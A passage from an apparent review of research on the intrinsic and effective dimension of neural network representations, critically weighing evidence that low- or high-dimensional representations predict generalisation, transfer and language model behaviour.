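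In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) call measures of the trained model, such as Birdal's, "completely different mathematical objects" from the dimension of data or representations. Evidence that either of these weight dimensions predicts generalisation doesn't support the claim about representations.

### Why fewer dimensions could help

The basic argument is that data with fewer dimensions take fewer examples to cover. Placing an example within 0.1 of every point on a line of length 1 takes roughly 10 examples. A square with sides of length 1 takes roughly 100, and a 20-dimensional cube takes about 10²⁰. So with the same number of examples, a new input is usually closer to a known one if the data have fewer dimensions.

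Konz and Mazurowski turn this into a scaling law, building on earlier work by Bahri and colleagues. Suppose a network gives the correct answer on all N training examples, and a new input lies at distance r from the nearest one. Between these two inputs, the network's output changes by at most K_f·r and the true label function by at most K_F·r, where K_f and K_F are Lipschitz constants, which limit how much each function can change per unit of distance. The network's error on the new input is then at most (K_f + K_F)·r. For data with intrinsic dimension k, the typical r shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k), and so does the limit on the error.

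They tested the law on seven sets of medical scans and four sets of ordinary images, training six kinds of network on two-class tasks with 500 to 1,750 images. Within each domain, test loss generally rose with the intrinsic dimension of the data. It rose much more steeply for medical images, and networks did worse on them even when the dimension and the number of training images were similar.

Konz and Mazurowski suggest that the labels account for much of this difference, though they acknowledge that other factors could contribute. They estimate K_F with label sharpness, which is the largest value, across pairs of images, of the difference in label divided by the distance between the images. A small tumour can change a scan's label while leaving most of the image unchanged, whereas photographs of different objects usually look quite different. Label sharpness was about 2.5 times as high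 in the medical datasets, so under the law the limit on the loss would also be about 2.5 times as high for the same dimension and sample size.

These experiments vary the data, so they don't show whether a network can improve its accuracy by compressing its representations of a given dataset. Datasets of higher dimension may simply be harder to learn. Konz and Mazurowski extend the law to representations and report that the dimension of the representations is at most about that of the data. But a network learns its representations from the training images, so the representations of new images may be further from those of the training images than the law predicts.

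### The convergence bound

Yu and colleagues apply the coverage argument directly to representations in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*. They prove a bound that compares a sample of representations with the distribution it comes from.

1. Split the network at any layer, and take the representations there.
2. Compare the distribution of n sampled representations with the distribution over all possible inputs. The Wasserstein distance between the two is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one into the other.
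3. Limit that distance. On average it is at most C·n^(−1/k), where C is a constant and k is slightly larger than the intrinsic dimension.
4. Convert distance into error. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving the probability by an average distance W changes the average loss by at most L·W.
5. Allow for the labels. Two almost identical representations can have different labels, which would make the loss jump. Yu and colleagues therefore replace each label with the best possible prediction from the representation, and add a term for the error that this introduces.

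Leaving out some constants, the result is

population risk ≤ empirical risk + L·(C·n^(−1/k) + D·√(log(1/δ)/n)) + label error.

The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. D is the largest distance between two representations. L depends on the Lipschitz constants of the later layers and of the best possible predictor, so a low dimension helps little if the later layers greatly magnify small differences. No layers follow the network's output, and Yu and colleagues argue that this is why the dimension of the final representation predicts generalisation so well.

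The effect of dimension on the main term is large:

| Samples n | n^(−1/k) for k = 5 | n^(−1/k) for k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

A thousand times as much data cuts the term by about three quarters in five dimensions, but by less than a third in twenty. Halving it takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many samples in five dimensions and 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many in twenty. Compression can help only so much, because the dimension as the theorem defines it is never below 2.

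### What the bound leaves out

The theorem assumes that the n samples are independent of the trained network, and its other assumptions keep the loss within a fixed range. Hoeffding's inequality, a much simpler result, then implies that the average loss on n independent samples differs from the population risk by an amount of order n^(−1/2), whatever the dimension. For 1,000 samples, n^(−1/2) is 0.03, compared with 0.25 or 0.71 in the table. Dimension is therefore not needed to explain why the gap is small where the theorem applies.

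The gap that needs explaining is between training and test data, but training examples are not independent of the network, because it has already adapted to them. Yu and colleagues recognise this and compute dimensions and Wasserstein distances from held-out data, but in their experiments on generalisation gaps they compute the empirical risk from the training set. The bound reasonably motivates those experiments, but it doesn't explain their results.

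The bound also doesn't imply that a low-dimensional representation is useful. A network that maps every input to the same point has dimension zero and a tiny generalisation gap, but it can't distinguish any classes. This failure appears in the formula's empirical risk and in its label error, which doesn't shrink with more samples. The bound doesn't depend on how variance is divided among directions, so an isotropic curve can have a better rate than a very anisotropic cloud.

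The experiments support parts of the argument. For representations from a small network trained to reproduce images of digits, the Wasserstein distance grew with estimated dimension and shrank with sample size, roughly as predicted. In ResNets trained on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, classes with higher-dimensional final representations tended to have larger generalisation gaps. Because this comparison is between classes, the pattern could arise because some classes are more varied and harder to learn.

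Yu and colleagues also made one direct attempt to lower the dimension. They narrowed the third layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10, which steadily reduced the dimension of its representations, but the generalisation gap did not shrink consistently. An upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant rose at the same time, which may have cancelled the benefit. That explanation agrees with the bound.

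### Newer evidence from large collections of models

In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the same correlation in modern image models. They mainly analysed ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks, in sizes from a few million parameters upwards. They estimated the dimension around each image from its 100 nearest neighbours and averaged the results. Models with lower local dimension had higher ImageNet accuracy.

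They also compared the models with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. For each small region of the brain, they trained a linear model to predict the response to a photograph from 300 principal components of a network's representation. Networks with lower local dimension gave better predictions, as did networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. In some higher visual areas, the median prediction accuracy reached about 60% of the maximum possible given the noise in the scans.

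The correlation was strongest for small neighbourhoods, weakened for larger ones and sometimes changed sign. When the researchers extended the analysis to 51 models from four architectures, they used the neighbourhood size that had worked best for each comparison, which was 50 images for accuracy and 1,000 for brain responses. Choosing the size this way makes the correlations look stronger, and a neighbourhood of 1,000 images is not very local.

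Model size is a more serious problem. When Yu, Ma and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the logarithm of the parameter count correlated at −0.756 with local dimension and 0.949 with accuracy. If dimension and accuracy were related only through size, their correlation would still be about −0.756 × 0.949, or −0.72. Models trained on more data also had lower dimension and higher accuracy. Yu, Ma and colleagues suggest that lower dimension may explain why larger models work better, but the same numbers would appear if size improved accuracy in some other way and reduced dimension as a side effect.

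Mordacq and colleagues used IdEst, their minimum-spanning-tree method, to estimate the intrinsic dimension of representations in 33 self-supervised models, which learn from images without category labels. On ImageNet and three other datasets, the rank correlation between dimension and the accuracy of a linear readout was about −0.8, so models with lower dimension usually had more accurate readouts. The dimension measured on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other datasets, which is some of the best evidence that low dimension is associated with better transfer.

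The evidence is less clear for choosing between versions of the same model. Mordacq and colleagues trained three kinds of model with many different settings. They picked the version with the lowest intrinsic dimension and compared it with the one selected by RankMe, an older method that picks the version with the highest effective rank. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of each selected version, in per cent.

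| Model | Worst to best version | Lowest intrinsic dimension | Highest effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5–69.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| DINO | 48.4–69.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 |
| I-JEPA | 49.0–66.5 | 66.4 | 61.9 |

Both rules avoided the worst versions, and neither was best for all three models. Good representations can therefore have both a low intrinsic dimension and a high effective dimension, as the curvature in VGG-16 would suggest. But when only VICReg's learning rate varied, the version with the lowest intrinsic dimension had an accuracy of 62.3%, close to the worst (62.2%) and well below the best (66.5%).

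Models trained on both images and text also departed from the trend, and the measure was less informative during the first ten passes through the data. Checking for a low dimension is most useful as a quick first test of a model that has already trained successfully. For the largest model Mordacq and colleagues timed, computing the dimension took 13 minutes, while training a linear readout took more than five hours.

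### Training accuracy and regularisation

Better classifiers often fit their training data better, so a correlation between low dimension and test accuracy could reflect training accuracy. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) removed this difference by comparing ResNet-18 networks that all reached perfect accuracy on the CIFAR training sets. They varied weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both are forms of regularisation, which makes a network less likely to fit accidental details of its training data.

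Stronger regularisation lowered the estimated dimension of the last layer on held-out images, and networks with a lower dimension generally had better accuracy. Training accuracy can't explain this correlation, but regularisation can, because weight decay and dropout change a network in many ways and could lower the dimension through one effect and improve generalisation through another.

Under very strong regularisation, the last-layer dimension kept falling, but accuracy on held-out images fell as well, while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Brown and colleagues attribute the drop in held-out accuracy to the early layers, where the dimension also fell sharply. The ratio of the highest dimension in any layer to the dimension in the last layer was a good indicator of accuracy. On this account, a classifier should first build a varied set of features and then discard the ones it doesn't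 need. If so, low dimension helps only in the late layers.

Brown and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. They trained 16 small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The last-layer dimension dropped abruptly when accuracy on new problems jumped. Its minimum averaged 8.5 in the networks that generalised and 16.2 in those that did not.

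The timing makes grokking stronger evidence than a comparison of finished networks, because training accuracy and the strength of weight decay stay the same while generalisation improves. But it doesn't show that the lower dimension causes the improvement. A network that discovers the rule for modular division will represent the problems more simply, so the lower dimension could be a result of learning to generalise. In some runs the dimension first rose as test accuracy began to improve, which doesn't fit the idea that compression comes first.

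### The rise in the middle layers

Language models show a similar rise and fall. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) gave 10,000 Wikipedia prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and recorded the last token's representation in each layer. The dimension estimated from these representations rose in the early layers and fell later. They cite the same pattern from Valeriani and colleagues (2023) and from Cheng and colleagues (2025), who call the peak a "high-dimensional abstraction phase".

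Schulte and Rügamer argue that such a rise can't be real, because nearly all the operations in a neural network are Lipschitz, and a Lipschitz function can't increase the dimension of a surface. The mismatch is even greater for language models. A finite vocabulary allows only a countable number of texts, and a countable set of points has dimension zero, whatever TwoNN or similar methods estimate.

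They attribute the rise to changes in the distances between neighbours. In the early layers, representations move away from their nearer and more distant neighbours by similar amounts. For example, if a point's two neighbours move from distances of 1 and 1.5 to 3 and 3.5, the ratio of the distances falls from 1.5 to 1.17. Methods that estimate dimension from these ratios then give a higher value. If every point had those two distances, the estimate would rise from about 2.5 to about 6.5.

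Stretching the data has the opposite effect. Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each image of a digit, the same for every pixel in the image. An extra source of variation can't lower the true dimension, but the estimate for the input images fell from about 13 to about 3 because most of the distance between images now came from brightness. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% of them correctly, and the estimate rose in its early layers as they reduced the influence of brightness. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) makes the general point that stretching one coordinate far enough reduces the measured dimension to one.

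A dominant direction can therefore produce a low estimate of intrinsic dimension even when it is irrelevant to the task. Schulte and Rügamer also found that, in all three language models, the estimated dimension rose and fell with the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is essentially the logarithm of the effective rank. Chun and colleagues' participation ratio for Llama 3, also from last tokens, followed a similar path. But the average cosine stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia through most of the layers.

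Intrinsic dimension and anisotropy can therefore be hard to measure separately. The test with artificial points showed that the spectrum alone did not produce the low estimate in VGG-16, but the spectrum could still affect how estimates change from layer to layer or differ between models.

Brown and colleagues had already acknowledged that the true dimension can't rise, but they defend the estimates as a useful measure of complexity. This seems reasonable for comparing networks. With a few thousand examples, the structure of the data at the distances between those examples matters, and a dimension defined at infinitely small distances may be irrelevant. But the estimates then need support from experiments, because the theorems about true dimension don't apply to them directly.

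## The case that high-dimensional representations generalise better

A representation that varies along many directions gives a readout for a new task more information to use. A classifier of cats and dogs needs only one direction to separate them, but if its representations also vary with fur length, posture and background, a new readout can use that variation to tell breeds apart or sort the photographs by location. On this view, a network that keeps only what its own task requires will do badly on other tasks, even though it does well on its own.

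Cover's theorem, from 1965, is the usual mathematical support for this view. It gives the probability that a linear readout without a constant term can separate points split at random into two groups, assuming the points have no accidental alignments. For 40 points, the probability is one half in 20 dimensions and about one in six million in five.

However, the theorem is about fitting examples, not predicting new ones. A readout that can separate almost any random grouping can also fit noise, so extra directions help only if they carry information relevant to the new task. The theorem is also an argument only for high rank, a weaker condition than high effective dimension.

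### Visual cortex and new categories

Elmoznino and Bonner argued for high effective dimension in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (2024). They measured effective dimension as the participation ratio of many image networks' responses to natural images, and used the same responses to predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans. Networks with a higher effective dimension tended to give better predictions for images left out of the fitting and to be better at learning new categories of image.

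The networks had not trained for either test, so the result fits the view well. It also seems to contradict Yu, Ma and colleagues, who found that networks with a lower local intrinsic dimension predict brain responses better. The same apparent conflict occurs in studies of ImageNet accuracy, where there is more evidence about its cause.

### RankMe

Researchers first used effective dimension as a practical tool in self-supervised learning. Many self-supervised methods train a network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. A network could achieve this by producing the same output for every image, so each method includes a way to prevent this collapse. The outputs can still collapse partially, occupying only a few directions, and this is hard to notice without labels.

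In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed detecting dimensional collapse with the effective rank, computed from singular values. They measured it on the output of the projector, a small network placed on top of the main one during training and then discarded. But in practice, the accuracy of a readout on the main network's representations is what matters.

The theoretical argument starts from the fact that a linear readout can't create new directions. Suppose there are K equally common classes, and each label is a list of K numbers, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These labels vary equally along K − 1 directions, so a linear readout of representations with rank R can explain at most R/(K − 1) of the label variance. With 1,000 classes and a rank of 100, that is about 10%. Once the rank reaches the number of classes, adding directions no longer raises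 this limit.

This limit applies to squared error and is much weaker for accuracy, which only requires the correct class to get the highest score. A linear classifier can identify 1,000 classes in two dimensions if they shrink to separate points around a circle, but such a low rank leaves the points so close together that even slight noise would cause mistakes.

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 ResNet-50 networks trained with five methods. Within a method, networks with a higher effective rank usually had better accuracy, both on ImageNet and on other datasets. Choosing settings by the highest rank instead of by labelled validation data lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. However, the best VICReg network for recognising car models did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient, and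 advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method.

Later results are less favourable, even when RankMe is used only to compare versions of the same method. In tests by Mordacq and colleagues, selecting by RankMe score identified the best version of VICReg but not of DINO or I-JEPA.

### The power-law exponent

In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) instead summarised the spectrum by how quickly its eigenvalues decline. They observed that the j-th largest eigenvalue is often roughly proportional to j^(−α), so a plot of the eigenvalues against j on logarithmic axes is roughly a straight line with slope −α. A small α means a slow decline and a high effective dimension. The idea came from recordings of the primary visual cortex in mice and macaques, where α is close to 1.

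They argue that α should be neither too large nor too small, on the basis of two theorems about training a linear readout by gradient descent:

- The training time grows in proportion to N^α, where N is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, going from α = 1 to α = 2 multiplies this quantity by 1,000, because the readout learns very slowly along weak directions.
- An upper bound on the error for new examples depends on the share of variance in the weaker directions, which grows as α falls.

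The best value of α should therefore lie in between, and they propose that it is near 1. A spectrum with α = 1 is far from isotropic. With 1,000 dimensions, its participation ratio is only 34, compared with 510 for α = 0.5 and 2.5 for α = 2. The theory favours a long-tailed spectrum, in which a few directions dominate but many others still carry some variance.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on nine image networks from three families, using representations from many layers. The closer α was to 1, the better a linear readout recognised objects in a new dataset, with correlations of about 0.92 in magnitude. But deeper layers had both an α closer to 1 and better accuracy, so depth alone could produce this correlation, since later layers have processed the image further whatever their spectrum.

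α-ReQ has not worked well for comparing networks. Garrido and colleagues found that its power law fits poorly when the outputs have partly collapsed. When they varied only VICReg's learning rate, choosing a network by α-ReQ gave 36.2% ImageNet accuracy, while choosing by RankMe gave 59.7%, the best available.

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested both measures on 260 image models. They found that α depends on which part of the spectrum is used to fit it, and that it had little consistent relation to accuracy. Among models with α below 1, those with a lower α tended to be more accurate on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, whereas if the best value were near 1, they should have been less accurate.

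### Effective dimension in 52 ImageNet classifiers

Yadav reports a stronger relation for networks trained with labels. The study covers 52 publicly available ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, with 1.2 to 306 million parameters and accuracies from 58% to 86%. It uses two measures:

- Output effective dimension is the participation ratio of the final representations.
- Total compression is the logarithm of that number divided by the participation ratio in the first measured layer. It is negative if the network reduces the effective dimension.

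Larger networks are usually more accurate, so Yadav also computed partial correlations, removing the part of each quantity that the logarithm of the parameter count predicts and correlating what is left.

| Correlation with accuracy | Raw, ImageNet images | Partial, ImageNet images | Partial, CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output effective dimension | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.72 |

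The headline figure of 0.75 comes from representations of CIFAR-10 images. Yadav calls this a transfer setting but describes no readout trained for the CIFAR-10 classes, so the experiment seems to test whether the geometry is similar on other images rather than whether the networks transfer.

The two results, that accurate networks have a high output dimension and that they compress more, can both be true if these networks have a much higher effective dimension in the first layer. Compression is the log of the output dimension minus the log of the first-layer dimension, with lower values meaning more compression. If the output term rises with accuracy while the difference falls, the first-layer term must rise even faster. The correlation between accuracy and compression may therefore reflect early layers more than what the network discards later.

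In language models, the correlation reverses. Yadav fine-tuned eight BERT-family models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and accuracy correlated at −0.96 with output effective dimension. ELECTRA-base reached 95.3% accuracy with a dimension of 1.27, while the smallest BERT reached 83.5% with a dimension of 4.43. On a three-class inference task, the correlation was −0.94, though with only four models.

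The number of classes may be a simple explanation. Under full collapse, the effective dimension would be one less than the number of classes, which is 1 for the reviews, 2 for the inference task and 999 for ImageNet. The best language models are close to these values, at 1.27 and 1.89. For ImageNet, the value is so high that a classifier can keep adding useful directions. If this is right, a good classifier has about as many dimensions as its classes require, and neither a high nor a low number is good in general.

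Yadav's experiments on CIFAR-10 networks fit this explanation. These networks separate ten classes, whose means can span at most nine directions. Keeping only the top nine principal directions of the final representations changed accuracy by at most 0.15 points in three networks, while keeping only eight lowered it by 2 to 3 points.

Yadav also added noise to the final representations and found that accuracy fell as effective dimension rose, with a correlation of −0.94. The paper presents this as proof that geometry affects accuracy, but here a higher dimension goes with lower accuracy, the reverse of the main result. Noise destroys information as well as spreading variance over more directions, and that loss is enough to explain the errors. The correlation also pools very different networks. At the highest noise level, ResNet-18 lost 1.5 points of accuracy as its effective dimension rose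 from about 10 to 229, while DenseNet-121 lost 76 points.

A further experiment on 15 text-generating models, including GPT-2 and Qwen, provides little evidence about generalisation because it did not measure accuracy. Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and "representation quality", but quality here means the output effective dimension, which is part of the formula for compression.

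### Why high and low dimension both go with ImageNet accuracy

Yadav found that accurate ImageNet classifiers have a high effective dimension, while Yu, Ma and colleagues found that they have a low local intrinsic dimension. These findings seem to conflict, but the two studies used different measures and models, and possibly different layers.

Arputharaj and colleagues help to separate these explanations by computing several measures on the same models, always using the main network's final representations. They then trained a linear readout for each dataset. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the readout's accuracy. Asterisks mark values statistically distinguishable from zero.

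| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | Effective rank | Effective rank divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.63* | 0.22* | −0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60* | 0.24* | −0.14 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76* | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Food-101 | −0.37* | 0.38* | −0.10 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18* | 0.46* | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21* | 0.42* | −0.55* |

On ImageNet, low intrinsic dimension and high effective rank both correlate with higher accuracy, in the same models and at the same layer. The difference in measures is therefore enough to explain why the correlations between dimension and accuracy have opposite signs. Neural collapse can produce both results. If 1,000 classes shrink to tight clusters whose centres point in many different directions, the representation as a whole has high effective rank, but the neighbourhood of each point is low-dimensional.

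The choice of models probably explains why Yadav's correlation is so much stronger. Yadav used only classifiers trained with labels, while Arputharaj and colleagues also included self-supervised models. They tested a close relative of the participation ratio, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. Its correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.10 for a linear readout, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.40 for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example. Intrinsic dimension had correlations of −0.63 and −0.67 with the same two accuracies, so the link between low intrinsic dimension and accuracy is more dependable.

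In the last two rows of the table, scenes and satellite images, effective rank predicts accuracy better than intrinsic dimension does. These images differ most from the objects in ImageNet. Much of the apparent benefit of a high effective rank may come from width, because a wider representation can have a higher effective rank and also gives the linear readout more features to use. Dividing effective rank by width removes its correlation with accuracy for scenes and reverses it for satellite images.

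### What a collapsed classifier discards

The strongest reason to expect high-dimensional representations to transfer better is that they can preserve variation within classes. An image's representation is the mean for its class plus a remainder that reflects how the image differs from others in the class. Training a classifier to the point of neural collapse shrinks this remainder towards zero, because the remainder doesn't help identify the class. If all images of dogs end up with the same representation, a readout can't use it to distinguish poodles from beagles.

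Low-dimensional representations can also make it harder to separate classes outside the training set. If all the variation in the representations of a network trained on ten classes lies in nine directions, a readout for 100 new classes has to separate them within those nine. A linear readout can magnify a direction with small variance, but this takes more examples, amplifies any noise, and fails if earlier layers have already removed the detail.

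The effective dimension of all the representations together can stay high even when each class has shrunk to a point. Studies of transfer therefore usually measure the spread within each class.

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) links greater class separation in image networks to features that transfer less well to new tasks. It cites earlier evidence that label smoothing and dropout, which can improve a classifier's accuracy on its own classes, produce features that transfer worse. Changing the training loss had a large effect on transfer, measured by a linear readout's accuracy on new tasks, but a much smaller effect on robustness, measured by accuracy on shifted images of the original classes.

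Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared layers of a VGG-17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse were worse for learning new classes (a correlation of −0.60) but better for detecting that an image belonged to no known class (0.77). Tight clusters leave more empty space between the known classes, so an unfamiliar image is easier to detect.

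Layers differ in more than collapse, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one for α-ReQ. Harun and colleagues also manipulated collapse directly. They added a penalty to the main network that pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour, which prevents the classes from shrinking to points. They then placed a projector with a fixed simplex structure on top of the network, which encourages collapse in the projector's output. They used the main network's representations for new classes and the projector's output to detect unfamiliar images. They report that this design does well at both tasks, which supports the claim that the tasks need different geometries.

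*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) takes a more favourable view of collapse. It finds that new classes also form tight clusters if they come from the same distribution as the training classes, and that a readout then needs very few examples to learn them. The two views are compatible. A network trained on many kinds of animal may place an unseen kind in a compact cluster, which makes it easy to learn. The same network may do badly at judging an animal's age, because collapse reduces differences within the training classes, including differences in age.

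### Predicting transfer from familiar data

If over-compression harms transfer, one should be able to detect the problem before seeing the new task. Chou and colleagues tried this using only data from the original classes. They treated the final representations of each class as a separate cloud, and asked how many random dimensions one must keep for the classes to remain linearly separable at least half of the time. Their theory gives this critical number as

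N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension of a class, R its radius relative to the distance of its centre, and Ψ a number from 0 to 1 called utility. D differs from the participation ratio because it gives more weight to points that matter for separating the classes. Ψ falls towards 0 if classes shrink to points, which is more compression than separation requires.

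According to the formula, a smaller D makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues found that a smaller D also predicts worse performance on new classes, so the compression that helps with the original task seems to hinder generalisation.

Chou and colleagues trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and weight decay. All had over 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy. They then trained a linear readout for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Within each kind of network, D had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.95 with accuracy on the new classes, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for accuracy on the old ones. The ordinary participation ratio of each class was less reliable, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.91.

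The relation holds only among trained networks of similar accuracy. Networks with random weights have a very high D but generalise badly.

Chou and colleagues then applied the method to ImageNet networks for which the PyTorch library provides two sets of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. The method predicts better transfer for the weights with higher D and Ψ, and makes no prediction if one set has higher D and the other has higher Ψ. In one RegNet, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lowered D from 11.1 to 8.6. A readout's accuracy at recognising aircraft models also fell, from 42.8% to 25.9%.

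Across 14 architectures and nine new datasets, the predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy. That baseline is easy to beat, because the newer weights usually transferred worse. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. The method's whole advantage over this rule comes from one architecture, a wide ResNet, for which it correctly favoured the newer weights. For the largest vision transformer, it was right in only one of nine comparisons. The CIFAR experiments are therefore better evidence for the link between D and transfer than the ImageNet ones.

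The link does not hold for every kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues added noise, blur and similar damage to CIFAR-10 images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance. This makes sense because the classes stay the same and the network doesn't need the detail it discarded. The initial geometry also matters less with full fine-tuning. Networks starting from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first, but both versions ended with similar performance.

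Mordacq and colleagues found that self-supervised models with a lower intrinsic dimension transfer better, which seems to contradict the case for high dimension. But their models had no class labels to collapse onto and differed widely in quality, so a low dimension could indicate successful training. Among classifiers that have all learned their task equally well, a low dimension within classes is more likely to mean that the representations have lost useful detail.

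### Expansion and compression in language models

Language models have no small set of classes to collapse onto, and their effective dimension both rises and falls during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed two families of models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, with up to 12 billion parameters. They used the last token's final representation, and computed effective rank from eigenvalues (though they call it RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues compute from singular values). Training loss fell steadily, but the geometry went through three phases:

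1. During a short warm-up, the representations collapse onto a few directions, and the model produces repetitive text.
2. The effective rank then rises two- to threefold.
3. Later it falls again, as variance becomes concentrated in the leading directions. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, further rises and falls may follow.

Li and colleagues measured how closely the language models reproduce short word sequences from the training data, to find out what the models learn in each phase. For each token of an answer, a reference model finds the longest sequence immediately before it that also occurs in the training data, and predicts whatever followed that sequence there. In the test questions, 89% of these sequences were at most five tokens long. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the reference model and the language model assign to the answers.

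In Pythia, memorisation rose while the effective rank was rising, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved both in that phase and in the later compression phase, when the effective rank fell. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, rose mostly during the compression phase.

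Li and colleagues conclude that expansion helps models memorise short sequences, while compression helps them use long-range context. This suggests that higher dimension is not always better, since the most striking improvement came as the effective rank fell. But TriviaQA tests the use of long-range context only indirectly, because its questions are short and mainly require stored facts. The models had also seen more text by then, which could have improved their answers regardless of any change in geometry. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

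Another of their experiments supports keeping many directions. In six models, removing the top ten principal directions changed SciQ accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Keeping only the top ten lowered accuracy from 84–97% to 16–23%, no better than guessing among four options, and keeping the top 50 gave only 31–33%. Most of the information these models need therefore lies outside the dominant directions, although those directions became stronger late in training. Coskun and colleagues found much larger losses after removing ten directions, but at a layer where the representations had just clustered by answer.

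Post-training also changes the geometry. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning on example answers and training on human preferences between pairs of answers both raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions lowered it. After reinforcement learning, the model was more likely to solve competition mathematics problems within 16 attempts, but less likely to solve them within 256. The lower effective rank accompanied less varied answers, which helps when attempts are few.

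### Size, data and training recipe

The main objection to this evidence is that networks with different effective dimensions usually differ in other ways that affect generalisation. Yadav's partial correlations adjust for the number of parameters but not for the training recipe. The four VGG networks in that study have 133 to 144 million parameters and accuracies of 69% to 74%, while the EfficientNets have at most 66 million and reach 78% to 84%. Adjusting for size makes the VGGs look even worse, but it doesn't account for differences in design and training. Any geometric feature that separates older families from newer ones would therefore appear to predict accuracy. The 52 networks also come from only 13 families, so they provide far fewer than 52 independent observations.

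Comparing the two sets of PyTorch weights removes differences in architecture and size, but the newer weights come from different training recipes, which can change geometry and transfer independently. The CIFAR-10 experiments by Chou and colleagues fix both the architecture and the data, but they vary the learning rate and weight decay. Either could reduce the spread within classes and harm transfer for an unrelated reason.

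An experiment that changes the spread directly avoids part of this problem. Harun and colleagues did this with a penalty that separates nearby representations, and the benefit they reported for new classes is some of the better evidence that preventing collapse helps. But separating nearby representations can preserve detail about individual images as well as increase the number of directions in use. The result therefore supports keeping variation within classes more than it supports a high effective dimension.

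## The case that geometry mostly reflects how a model was trained

Batch size, optimiser and architecture affect both a network's representations and its accuracy, so geometry and accuracy can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Researchers have proposed several ways that training or architecture could produce anisotropy. Finding the cause doesn't settle whether anisotropy matters, because a side effect of training can still help or harm generalisation. Experiments that change the geometry and measure whether performance changes provide more direct evidence.

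### The push on rare tokens

An early explanation starts from the gradient of the next-token loss. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, considered a position with final representation h, where the model gives token i the probability p_i and token t actually comes next. The logit of token i is e_i·h, where e_i is its row in the unembedding matrix. The push takes two lines to derive:

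loss = −log p_t = −e_t·h + log Σ exp(e_i·h)

−∂loss/∂e_i = (1 − p_i)·h if i = t, and −p_i·h otherwise

Each training step pulls the correct token's row of the output embedding matrix towards the hidden state h and pushes every other row away from it. A token that occurs once in a million positions gets one pull and nearly a million small pushes. If the hidden states share a large common component, most of these pushes point the same way for every rare token, so the rows of rare tokens drift together.

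Gao and colleagues also analysed a token that never occurs. If some direction has a negative dot product with every representation, the loss keeps falling as the token's row grows without limit along that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the representations, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

Standard layer normalisation almost guarantees this condition. Its output in coordinate j is h_j = g_j·n_j + b_j, where the normalised values n_j sum to zero and g_j and b_j are learned constants. The sum of h_j/g_j therefore equals the sum of b_j/g_j for every input. Unless the sum of b_j/g_j is zero, the representations lie on a plane that doesn't pass through the origin.

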